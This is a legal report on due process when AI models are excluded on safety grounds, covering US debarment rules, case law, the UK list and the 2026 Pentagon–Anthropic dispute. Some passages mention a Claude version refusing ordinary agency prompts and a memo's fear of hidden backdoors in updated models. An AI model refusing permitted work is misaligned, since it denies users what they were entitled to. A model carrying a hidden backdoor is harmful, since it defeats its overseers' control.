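# Contestability and due process when AI systems are excluded on safety grounds

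## Ways of excluding an AI model, and what due process means

Governments and large companies buy AI models, keep lists of the models their staff may use, and sometimes exclude a model because they judge it unsafe. They may base that judgment on an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An exclusion here is any decision by a regulator or buyer that keeps a model or its developer out of a contract, a list or a market. Contestability is the excluded party's practical ability to learn the reasons for the decision, answer them and have the decision reviewed. Due process is a narrower, constitutional requirement that a government follow a fair procedure, chiefly notice and a chance to be heard, before it takes away certain protected interests.

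A developer that learns of an exclusion will want to know who decided, on what evidence, and who can reverse the decision. The law entitles the developer to full answers for some exclusions, but nobody owes it any answer for others.

Most writing about contestability and AI concerns people judged by automated systems rather than developers. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* defines contestability as a person's right to know why a government decision is being made and to challenge it, and focuses mainly on benefit claimants. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for a "credible second look", meaning an accessible way to object, an impartial review and a remedy that works. He also warns against treating benchmarks and audits as proof that a decision is acceptable. These ideas apply reasonably well to developers, though a developer usually has lawyers and money, and knows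 its own product better than the agency does.

### From a lost bid to an order against release

Exclusions differ in what they hit (one version of a model, a product line or the whole company) and in how much business goes with them. Roughly from mildest to most severe:

1. Not being chosen. The buyer picks a rival or lets a contract lapse. This falls on whatever the developer offered, usually a particular model version, and the developer can bid again.
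2. Contract termination. The buyer ends an agreement early. This falls on the product that the contract covers, which may be a single version or a line of successive ones.
3. Removal from an approved list. This normally falls on the listed version or service, but every office that buys from the list stops buying at once.
4. A ban on use by other contractors. The government tells its suppliers to keep a product out of their work for it. The ban can name a product line or a company, and it reaches private customers (the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic concerns an exclusion of this kind).
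5. Debarment. This falls on the company, and closes nearly all government work to it for a fixed period, whatever it is selling.
6. An order against release. The government forbids the developer to publish a model or to sell access to it. The order may cover only one version, but it closes the private market too. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss licensing schemes of this sort, which could control training, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and access through a developer's servers.

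The ranking is rough. A company that sells only to the government may suffer more from debarment than a large developer would from an order against one version of a model, which it can retrain and resubmit.

An exclusion can also have much wider effects than its form suggests. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products, Inc. v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered the case of a milk supplier to US bases overseas. On March 21, 1979, a contracting officer in Okinawa concluded from an audit report that the company "lacked integrity", and his office wired the report to Yokohama the same day. The company was the low bidder in both places and lost both contracts. Formally, it had only lost two bids, the mildest form of exclusion. But almost all of its business was with the government, and the finding would have counted against it in every later bid. The court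 treated the company as effectively barred from virtually all government work. An evaluation report shared among agencies could effectively bar an AI developer in the same way, without any official ever deciding to debar it.

### What fair procedure consists of

A fair procedure gives the developer notice of the proposed exclusion in time to act on it, the reasons for it, access to the evidence to check those reasons, and a chance to answer before the decision becomes final. The person deciding should have no stake in the outcome, and someone else should be able to review the decision afterwards.

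The closest precedent for how much of each a developer can expect comes from aviation. In the D.C. Circuit's *Reeve Aleutian Airways, Inc. v. United States* (1993), an Alaskan airline that carried military personnel challenged its suspension by a Defense Department safety board. The board had relied on an inspection by another agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), much as a buyer of AI might rely on another agency's test. The FAA's report was 90 single-spaced pages long and listed 384 alleged deficiencies. The board told Reeve that the report raised serious doubts about the airline's training, procedures and the airworthiness of its aircraft, and invited it to a hearing.

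Reeve complained that nobody had told it which of the 384 items mattered. The court found that the whole report mattered, and that an experienced carrier with a lawyer could work out which charges were the most serious. The board had also named an official who would take questions. The judges contrasted this with an earlier case in which a notice left elderly Medicare patients guessing which of two reasons explained a refusal. Courts are likely to treat AI developers like the airline rather than the patients.

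Reeve had easy access to the evidence because it had the inspection report. The equivalent for an AI evaluation would be the prompts, the model's responses, the scoring rules and the testers' settings, which an agency may be reluctant to hand over. Redaction is an old problem in contracting. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests from losing bidders, once considered a case in which the Army rejected a firm based on a report by criminal investigators without first letting the firm respond, and then gave it only a redacted copy.

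Reeve had a chance to answer and sent in almost 200 pages. Its president then told the board that his presentation would take no more than 90 seconds, called no witnesses, and faced two hours of questions. One recommendation in Lawfare is that if the law sets a criterion such as "medical necessity", a claimant must be free to raise relevant facts that the automated process ignored. By the same reasoning, a developer should be able to argue that its model meets the legal criterion of safety even though it failed the test.

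The same board brought the charges against Reeve and decided them, and Reeve did not object to that. Reeve could appeal to two military commanders and then to a court. In an earlier round, the judges had found the board's explanation (that Reeve "still fail[ed] to comply" with FAA rules) too thin to review and sent the case back. The board then produced a letter discussing about 70 specific items. Courts have their own motive for insisting that agencies give real reasons, because without them review is impossible as well as unfair.

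### Who must prove what, and how closely a court looks

The burden of proof determines which side must prove its case, and therefore which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how sure the first decision-maker must be of a fact before acting on it. In US civil litigation the usual standard is preponderance of the evidence, under which a fact need only be more likely true than not. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that more demanding standards, such as clear and convincing evidence, are exceptions that need a special justification.

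Under the airlift board's rules, the board did not have to present any evidence at the hearing, while the carrier had to rebut the charges by clear and convincing evidence. A carrier that could show only that it was probably safe remained excluded. The D.C. Circuit let these rules stand. If an AI agency copied them, a developer whose model had failed a test would have to prove the model safe. That is hard to do, because further testing can show only that the model behaved well in the situations tested.

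The standard of review, which people often confuse with the standard of proof, governs how closely a court or appeal body re-examines an earlier decision. At one extreme, the reviewer decides the matter afresh. At the other is arbitrary and capricious review, the usual US approach to agency action, in which the court considers whether the agency reasoned from its record, not whether the court would have decided the same way.

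In *Old Dominion*, the audit had found three "irregularities" in the milk contract, all of which depended on disputed readings of complicated contract terms. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the officers' finding that the company lacked integrity, because a detailed report gave them a reasonable basis for it. The court never decided whether the company had cheated. An AI developer could likewise lose in court without any judge concluding that its model is unsafe. The developer's only chance to argue about the facts may therefore be before the agency decides.

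### The constitutional test in the United States

US courts analyze due process claims in two steps. First they ask whether the government has taken away a protected interest in "liberty" or "property". If not, the claim fails, however unfair the decision looks. If so, they ask how much procedure the person or firm should have had.

The leading case on the first step is the Supreme Court's *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). A Wisconsin state university chose not to renew David Roth's one-year teaching appointment and gave no reason. The Court held that he had no property interest in another year, because property requires "a legitimate claim of entitlement" from a source such as a statute, a contract or a settled understanding. Wanting or expecting the job was not enough. On this reasoning, a developer that loses a competition for a contract has no property interest in it, but a developer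 has a better argument if the government ends its contract halfway through.

For licenses, it is hard to tell when the entitlement begins. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, but note that money already spent on development might create an expectation of one. They advise legislators to specify in the statute when the entitlement begins, and to let licenses expire unless the developer renews them. Once a developer holds a license, they argue, a court may well require a hearing before the government takes it away. They cite as precedent *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a case about driver's licenses.

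A liberty interest is the more promising route for an excluded developer, since it doesn't depend on any right to the contract. In *Roth* the Supreme Court said the case would have been different if the state had accused Roth of dishonesty, or had barred him from all other state universities. Becoming "somewhat less attractive" to other employers did not count. Damage to reputation alone is not enough either. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976) a police chief circulated a man's photograph to shopkeepers under the heading "active shoplifters". The Court found no liberty interest, because the man had lost nothing more tangible, such as government employment. Lawyers sum up the two requirements as stigma plus some loss of status or opportunity.

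Companies can have liberty interests too. The government denied this in *Old Dominion*, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed because corporations make contracts and carry on a trade. It held that the milk supplier should have received notice of the charges and whatever chance to respond the schedule allowed. The officers had spoken to the company repeatedly in the five days before final bids without mentioning its integrity. Even so, the court did not award it the contracts. A firm that wins such a case gets an opportunity to clear its name, but the buyer may still turn it down for other reasons.

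In *Reeve*, the D.C. Circuit disagreed with a lower court and treated "unsafe" as a stigma like "dishonest," because an allegation that a carrier endangers lives bears on its integrity and business reputation. The government had already conceded the liberty interest, however, so the parties never really contested the point. The same court had earlier refused to find a liberty interest where an agency dismissed an employee for unsatisfactory job performance. An agency that excludes one version of a model for a poor test score could plausibly describe its decision as a complaint about performance. That would be harder if the agency had announced that the developer was a danger to the public.

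For the second step, courts weigh three factors from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of more safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a state agency reviewed his medical reports, and he wanted a full hearing before the payments stopped. The Court ruled against him, reasoning that he would receive back pay if he won later, that he could see his file and reply in writing, and that a hearing would reveal little about the "routine, standard, and unbiased medical reports" by specialists on which such cases usually depend.

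An agency defending an AI exclusion would surely compare its evaluation to those medical reports. The strength of that comparison depends on whether the test is routine and the testers have no stake in the result. The case for a hearing is stronger if the method is new or if scoring the responses takes a lot of judgment.

In *Reeve*, the D.C. Circuit applied the three factors to a safety exclusion. The airline, Reeve, was losing over $20,000 a day in military business, and its civilian traffic had halved. The court accepted that this was a serious loss but found the risk of error minimal, because Reeve had the detailed report and every chance to rebut it. A full evidentiary hearing would also have been very costly to the board, so the court upheld the suspension procedure. A developer that received only a score or a one-page summary would have a considerably better case than Reeve did.

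Mashaw objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the test focuses too much on technique and neglects the values due process is meant to serve. An exception allows the government to act first in an emergency and hold the hearing later. Mark and Scher give the seizure of diseased food as an example, and expect that courts would allow the same for a dangerous model.

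Due process does not bind private buyers, because it constrains only "governmental decisions", as the Supreme Court said in *Mathews*. A bank or hospital chain that drops a model as unsafe owes the developer no notice, reasons or appeal unless a contract or statute requires them. Abiri points out that the public often judges powerful private companies by public standards anyway, but this point is about legitimacy and does not give an excluded developer grounds to sue.

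### Two kinds of mistake

A false exclusion bars a model that is acceptably safe, and a false clearance admits one that is not. Some procedural rules mostly trade one mistake for the other. If the developer carries the burden of proof, doubtful models stay out, so false exclusions rise and false clearances fall. A demanding standard of proof for the agency has the opposite effect. So does a rule that suspends the exclusion while the developer appeals, because an unsafe model then stays in use until the appeal ends. The Supreme Court noted another effect of such a rule in *Mathews*, which is that nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if benefits continued until it was held.

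Other rules can reduce both mistakes. A developer that sees the test records may notice that the testers ran the wrong version or misconfigured it. The agency may also learn from the developer's answers about a problem the test missed.

The *Mathews* test treats the two mistakes unequally. Its second factor counts only wrongful deprivations, here false exclusions, while false clearances are considered as part of the government's interest. The harms also differ in who bears them and whether they can be undone. Eldridge could have recovered his back pay, but a developer may never win back customers lost during an appeal, and people injured by an unsafe model were not parties to the hearing. The airlift board's rules dealt with this by putting a time limit on the risk of a false exclusion. The board could ground a carrier immediately and without notice, but the order lapsed after 30 days unless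 the board began suspension proceedings, with notice and a hearing.

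## Suspension and debarment of US government contractors

Like the airlift board, agencies that buy from ordinary contractors can act against a company before hearing from it. Once an agency proposes to debar a company, federal agencies generally stop giving it new work, and the exclusion does not lapse after 30 days if the case is unresolved. *Subpart 9.4* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, covers both debarment, which lasts for a fixed period, and suspension, which lasts while an investigation or legal case is under way. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* describes both as ways for agencies to avoid vendors that have failed, or seem likely to fail, to meet their obligations.

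The government is rewriting the whole FAR, but so far these rules have kept their place and numbering. They are in subpart 9.4 of both the codified text of March 2026 and the *FAR Overhaul* model text, which the FAR Council (the body that writes the regulation) posted in August 2025. Nearly all agencies have adopted the Council's model texts, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Council published a formal proposal for this part of the FAR on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for a final rule. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the formal proposals go further than the model texts, so details could still change. This report describes the codified version.

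Some AI purchases fall outside these rules. When the Council last amended the rules, in January 2025, it declined to extend them to "other transaction agreements", according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule*. The Defense Department often uses these flexible agreements, which the FAR doesn't cover, to buy prototype technology.

### From the notice to the decision

In each case, the agency's suspending and debarring official sends the notice and later makes the decision. The official can choose to send a "pre-notice letter" first, which does not exclude the company and gives it a chance to explain itself.

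The notice of proposed debarment must state the legal cause and describe the conduct or transactions behind it, but it need not include the evidence. In 2025 the Council also rejected a proposal to require agencies to supply the administrative record with the notice, according to the same Wiley alert. A developer might therefore learn that its model failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, and the date of the test, without seeing any of the prompts or responses.

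The exclusion is already in force by then. The agency has three working days to enter the company in the System for Award Management, a government database that contracting officers must check before making any award. The exclusion applies across the executive branch and by default covers every division of the company, though an agency head can make an exception for a compelling reason. Existing contracts may continue unless the agency head orders otherwise, but agencies generally can't extend them or add work.

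Contractors may not give a debarred company subcontracts worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason. That limit exempts "commercially available off-the-shelf" items, so a defense contractor could keep buying a debarred developer's standard AI model if it counts as off-the-shelf. A supply chain designation, like the one the Pentagon used against Anthropic, can restrict contractors' purchases more broadly.

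Some commenters on the 2025 amendments (*Federal Register*, 2025) objected that a proposal for debarment alone should not exclude anyone. They called immediate exclusion "particularly unwarranted" in cases that need fact-finding.

The Council kept the rule anyway. The objection seems good, since cases with disputed facts are the most likely to be mistaken and take the longest to finish.

The company has 30 days after receiving the notice to respond in writing, in person or through a representative. The response must point to specific facts that contradict the notice, not just make a general denial. If the response raises a genuine dispute over a material fact, and the case isn't based on a conviction or civil judgment, the agency must hold a further proceeding. There the company can bring a lawyer, submit documents, call witnesses and confront "any person the agency presents". If the agency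 relies on a written test report and presents no one, the company may have no one to question.

An AI developer's claim that the testers switched off the filter shipped with its product would raise a dispute of this kind. An argument that the test measures danger poorly is harder to classify. The official could treat it as a disagreement about judgment and decide it on the written submissions alone.

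When no facts are in dispute, the official has 45 days after the record closes to decide, and can extend that deadline for good cause. Since the record stays open for the 30 days the company has to respond, even a simple case can keep a company out for about 75 days. Disputed cases have no fixed deadline and require written findings of fact, which the official may ask a colleague to make. The official can reject the colleague's findings only if they are arbitrary and capricious or clearly erroneous.

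Unless the debarment is based on a conviction or civil judgment, the agency must prove the cause by a preponderance of the evidence. Debarment should generally last no more than three years. The debarring official can extend it, but not solely because of the facts that led to the original debarment. The official can also shorten it if, for example, new evidence emerges or the company changes ownership.

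Subpart 9.4 provides no appeal to a higher official. A company that wants an outside review has to sue, and courts generally apply the deferential arbitrary and capricious standard. They are stricter about notice. In *Friedler v. General Services Administration* (2017), which the law firm Venable (2017) analyzed, the agency had debarred a man partly on two grounds missing from its notice, both involving conduct that happened after the notice was sent. The court found this unlawful, and said the agency would have owed him notice even if it had used the new grounds only to lengthen the debarment. An agency that proposes to debar a developer over one evaluation, then relies on another it ran while the case was pending, would have the same problem.

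### Present responsibility

Agencies may debar a contractor only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment". The debarring official therefore has to judge whether the company is a responsible contractor now, which lawyers call present responsibility. Past misconduct is evidence, but it doesn't settle the question.

The agency has the burden of establishing a cause for debarment. If it does, the burden shifts to the company to satisfy the official that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. A company with past misconduct can still meet this test if it has really changed. Subpart 9.4 lists 17 factors to consider, the last of which is a catch-all. Several concern the company's conduct before it was caught, such as whether it had effective internal controls and whether it reported the problem itself. Others concern its conduct afterward, including whether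 it cooperated, paid what it owed, disciplined those responsible and fixed the cause.

Many cases end in a negotiated outcome instead of a decision on debarment, which is why the law firm Bradley (2026) advises contractors to approach the official's office early. The outcome is usually an administrative agreement, in which the agency leaves the company eligible for work and the company typically promises measures such as ethics training, regular reports and an independent monitor. The agency must upload the agreement to a government database of contractors' records within three working days.

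An agreement might let outside auditors inspect an AI developer's test records, or require the developer to report serious failures in its internal evaluations. The government could well learn more that way than by excluding the company. But a company that is already losing business has a strong reason to sign whether or not the accusation is true, and the agreement may leave the facts unresolved.

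### Suspension

Suspension requires less proof than debarment because it protects the government during an investigation. The official must have adequate evidence, meaning enough information to support a reasonable belief, and must conclude that immediate action is necessary.

| | Debarment | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Preponderance of the evidence, or a conviction or civil judgment | Adequate evidence, such as an indictment |
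| Start of exclusion | When the agency proposes debarment | When the agency suspends the company |
| Chance to respond | 30 days from notice, before the final decision | 30 days from notice, after the suspension begins |
| Hearing on disputed facts | Required, unless there is a conviction or civil judgment | Prosecutors' advice or an indictment can rule it out |
| Length | Generally up to 3 years | 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask, unless legal proceedings begin |

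Both exclude the company before it has answered, so they differ less in timing than they appear to. They differ more in what the company can find out. A suspension notice has to describe the alleged irregularities, but "without disclosing the Government's evidence". If prosecutors advise that a hearing would harm the government's interests in a related case, the company gets no hearing on the facts. The 18-month limit no longer applies once legal proceedings have begun.

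When weighing evidence, agencies should consider how much information they have, how credible it is and whether anything corroborates it. A government body's official findings on factual or legal matters automatically count as adequate evidence. An agency might argue that this covers a report by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. Even if it does, the report would have to be evidence of a cause for suspension, and a poor safety score isn't obviously such a cause.

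### How courts built these protections

This line of law began with *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), in which the D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by future Chief Justice Warren Burger, held that an agency can't debar a contractor without first establishing fair and uniform procedures. The Commodity Credit Corporation, a federal agency, had moved by telegram in January 1960 to exclude the Thos. P. Gonzalez Corporation, which bought surplus farm goods from it for export. LexPlug's summary lists the minimum requirements as notice of specific charges, a chance to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and findings based on a record. Much of subpart 9.4 follows that outline.

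Burger reasoned that debarment "directs the power and prestige of government" at a particular person and may do serious economic harm. A district court quoted him in *Roemer v. Hoffmann* (1976) and added that the official must take great care to get the decision right.

Agencies can avoid suspension and debarment procedures by finding a company "nonresponsible", which formally applies only to the contract at hand. *Old Dominion*, the 1980 case involving a milk supplier, made it harder for agencies to do this without giving the company notice.

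De facto debarment occurs when an agency shuts a firm out of future work without using the debarment procedure. To prove it, the firm usually has to show that the agency has said it will not deal with the firm or has behaved in a way that amounts to the same thing, and one lost bid is not enough to show this.

A successful challenge to a de facto debarment may only prompt the agency to exclude the contractor formally. In *ATL, Inc. v. United States* (1984), the low bidder on four Navy solicitations alleged that the Navy's delays amounted to de facto debarment. The Claims Court set a trial for July 18, 1983. On July 15, the Navy formally suspended the company and immediately awarded three of the four contracts to other bidders. The court temporarily blocked those awards on July 18.

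The current rules would help an AI developer a little if agencies quietly stopped buying from it. A contracting officer who rejects a company that would otherwise win a contract, on the grounds that it is nonresponsible, must sign a statement of the reasons. If the reason is poor performance or a lack of integrity, and the contract is large enough, the finding also goes into the database of contractors' records, where other agencies will see it. Officers who see such a finding must ask the company for more information. These rules don't apply when an agency chooses another model, and a developer would find it hard to prove that a series of such choices amounted to a ban.

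### The UK's debarment list

The US by default excludes a contractor before hearing its response, while the UK's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, gives a supplier time to respond first. A minister investigates, notifies the supplier, considers its response and reports the findings. Before adding the supplier to the central debarment list, the minister must give notice and wait eight working days. During that time the supplier can ask a court for interim relief, and the minister can't add the supplier to the list while the request is pending.

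A supplier has 30 days to appeal and must show that the minister made a material mistake of law. A developer that argues only that the minister misjudged its model would probably lose.

Most grounds for listing concern misconduct or poor performance, and the minister must also consider whether the problem is continuing or likely to recur, a test similar to present responsibility. The national security ground instead requires a threat to the country, which a supplier may pose without having done anything wrong. The minister can limit a mandatory national security exclusion to particular kinds of contract, such as those for sensitive sites. A limited exclusion would suit a concern about an AI model better than a general finding that its developer is untrustworthy, although "threat to national security" is vague enough to cover much more than test results.

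### A failed evaluation and a falsified one

Suppose a developer supplies a model that federal staff use for research and drafting. Government testers find that, with some persistence, they can get it to give useful help with a cyberattack. The developer had disclosed similar results from its own tests before signing the contract, and it gives the testers everything they ask for.

The agency would struggle to find a cause for debarment. Most of the listed causes are offenses or breaches of specific legal duties. The closest is a serious contract violation, such as willful failure to perform or a history of unsatisfactory performance. One failed test is neither, particularly if the contract never required the model to pass it. The agency could use the catch-all, which covers any other cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects the contractor's present responsibility, but the developer's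 candor is good evidence that it is responsible. Several of the 17 factors count in the developer's favor, and others, such as whether managers recognize the seriousness of the misconduct, do not apply.

Debarment is also poorly suited to excluding one unsafe model. It would keep out the developer's other products and its next model, even if the next model were safe. Meanwhile, the failed model could stay in use, because existing contracts may continue. The debarring official can limit a debarment to particular commodities, perhaps to one line of models, but would still need a cause.

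The FAR has tools that judge the product instead. Agencies keep lists of qualified products for some purchases. Under the overhaul's model text, they can remove a product without warning if it no longer meets the requirement, but must then promptly tell the supplier specifically why. In first article testing, the agency approves a sample before the contractor delivers the rest. The solicitation must set out what the sample has to do and which tests it will undergo. Agencies don't normally use first article testing for products already on the commercial market, so it would need some adapting for AI. Both tools let a developer fix the model and try again.

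Debarment becomes more plausible if the same developer repeatedly delivers models that fail, or promises repairs and doesn't make them. Such failures are evidence about the company's controls, and they begin to amount to "a history of unsatisfactory performance".

Suppose instead that an employee altered the test results the developer gave the agency. Falsifying records is a listed ground for suspension on adequate evidence, so the agency could suspend the developer at once. A conviction or civil judgment for the falsification would be a cause for debarment. Without one, the agency could use the catch-all and prove the falsification by a preponderance of the evidence. It wouldn't have to prove the model unsafe, since a company that fakes its test results is a risk to the government even if the model is safe.

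The agency can attribute the employee's conduct to the company if it occurred in the course of the employee's duties, or if the company knew of it or approved. Under the mitigating factors, a developer would have a good case for an administrative agreement if it found the alteration itself, reported it, disciplined those involved and gave an independent team control of its testing, but not if its managers had ordered the alteration.

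Real cases may be less clear. A developer might run an evaluation ten times and submit only the best result, or use settings that the agency considers unrealistic. Its figures would then differ from the government's even though nobody made them up. Whether that was deceptive depends on what the developer told the agency about its method and what the agency had asked for. The fact-finding hearing would be valuable because the people who ran the tests could explain what they did, but the developer would probably still be excluded while it waited for one.

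## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude AI models, after a dispute over a contract term. The exclusion involved no debarment proceedings and no failed or falsified test. The Pentagon's two designations relied on separate statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The D.C. Circuit upheld the other on September 25, by two votes to one.

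### From a contract term to a ban

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the mostly undisputed facts in Lin's order, the relationship had gone well. Anthropic had passed 18 months of vetting for a top secret facility clearance, and Claude had a FedRAMP authorization, the government's security approval for cloud services. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the terms of use for military customers barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

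That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that training and testing Claude had convinced the company that the model wasn't safe for either use. He also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

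On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.) He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said nothing about the models being unsafe or insecure. But he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

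At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" and that the decision was final. The formal designations are dated March 3, and Anthropic received notice of them on March 4. Michael had emailed Amodei that morning about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

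The formal designations were narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Still, over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

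The exclusion was not based on a failed evaluation. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behavior with baselines. The government did not point to a test that Claude had failed, or claim that its audit of the Anthropic software already in use had found anything malicious. Only Anthropic used test results to argue that Claude was unsafe for some purpose. The government's one complaint about performance concerned the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts in 2025. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

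The exclusion was hard to contest in the usual way because it was not based on a test. Anthropic had no score to dispute and no transcripts to check for a wrong setting. Retraining the model would not have helped either, because the Pentagon objected to what the company might do in the future. The lack of a test also left the Pentagon without a measurement to rely on in court, so the case depended on whether its stated reasons were believable.

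### Two statutes with similar names for the risk

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code grew out of a 2010 concern that the globalized technology industry left the military open to attack through its suppliers. It covers only national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology more generally.

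| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of War | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Similar acts, or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
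| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice of the recommendation, then 30 days to respond |
| Urgent cases | No exception needed | The agency can exclude first and hear the company later |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

Lin suggested that section 3252 omits advance notice because Congress expected most targets to be foreign adversaries, who generally have no due process rights. The statute relies on internal checks instead. The Secretary must report to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work, and Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

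Section 4713 gives the company a right of reply, but lets an agency head postpone it if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The agency must then give notice and consider the response as soon as practicable. Hegseth invoked this exception, so Anthropic got no more advance notice under section 4713 than under section 3252. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its opening brief that it did not receive the determination itself, dated March 3, until March 19.

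The routes to court also differ. A company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 limits judicial review, but a Lawfare analysis argued that the limit may protect only the government's decisions to withhold information, and that it doesn't protect actions outside the statute. Anthropic filed challenges to both designations on March 9. It has to win both cases, because either designation alone would keep it out of military work.

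### What Judge Lin decided

Lin first blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation on March 26, in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but never asked for an emergency stay. Lin's August order made the result permanent on nearly all of Anthropic's claims without a trial, because she found no dispute about the material facts.

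She called the record "slim". The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael approved on March 2, after the president's and Hegseth's announcements and a day before the formal designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought its red lines had been crossed. He also warned that new versions might contain hidden biases or back doors. In his account, the risk had grown from a manageable business problem to an "unacceptable national security threat" during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

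On due process, Lin applied a test that requires both stigma and a lost opportunity. The stigma came from the government officially labeling Anthropic an adversary and the president saying it was putting American lives at risk. The lost opportunity was the right to be considered for federal work. Lin relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, decided nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit found a liberty interest where the Pentagon had put a company on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Being on the list made the company ineligible for certain contracts.

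The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, so it could not have suffered much stigma. Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth came after her injunction. She did not decide whether Anthropic also had a property interest in its existing contracts.

She then considered the risk of error, the second *Mathews* factor, and found that Michael's main fear rested on a technical mistake. According to declarations the government did not rebut, a Claude model doesn't change once it is running on military systems, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it off or see the prompts. An "update" is a newly trained replacement, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to deploy it.

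The government's filings are the best evidence that notice would have helped. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on March 24, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updated models. By the summer the government was telling Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern". Anthropic could probably have cleared this up in a letter before February 27 if anyone had told it what the concern was.

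Lin also found no urgency that would justify acting before giving notice. Her example of urgency was a suspected terrorist group that could move its money if the government warned it of a freeze. Anthropic could not tamper with the models already in use, and the Pentagon could decline to install new ones. Secrecy did not justify withholding notice either, because the government had filed the whole record on the public docket. The government also noted that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterward, but she held that, without a strong reason for delay, these options could not replace advance notice.

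She set a fairly modest standard for notice, under which the Pentagon should have told Anthropic about the proposed designation, disclosed the unclassified material behind it and allowed a written rebuttal. She accepted that many section 3252 designations would need no advance notice, for instance when the target is a foreign company without due process rights or the danger is immediate.

### Missed steps, pretext and retaliation

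Lin held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. Michael had written that the company posed such a risk because its restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin read the statute as covering covert acts such as hidden code, not open disagreement over a contract. She noted that many technology vendors could try to slip something harmful into an update, but only Anthropic had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

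By her account, the government conceded that it had made procedural errors but called them harmless. Hegseth had stated in boilerplate that less intrusive measures were unavailable, yet nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. His six identical letters to Congress left out the required discussion of such measures. The under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. He explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments in a reorganization, but the Pentagon had not changed its regulation to match.

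This last error is the most worrying for other developers. A negotiator who can't get the terms he wants is badly placed to judge whether the other side is a security threat. The intelligence office might have reached the same conclusion, but the author of its assessment would have had less of a stake in the result. Lin held that an error is harmless only if it clearly made no difference, and she could not be sure of that here.

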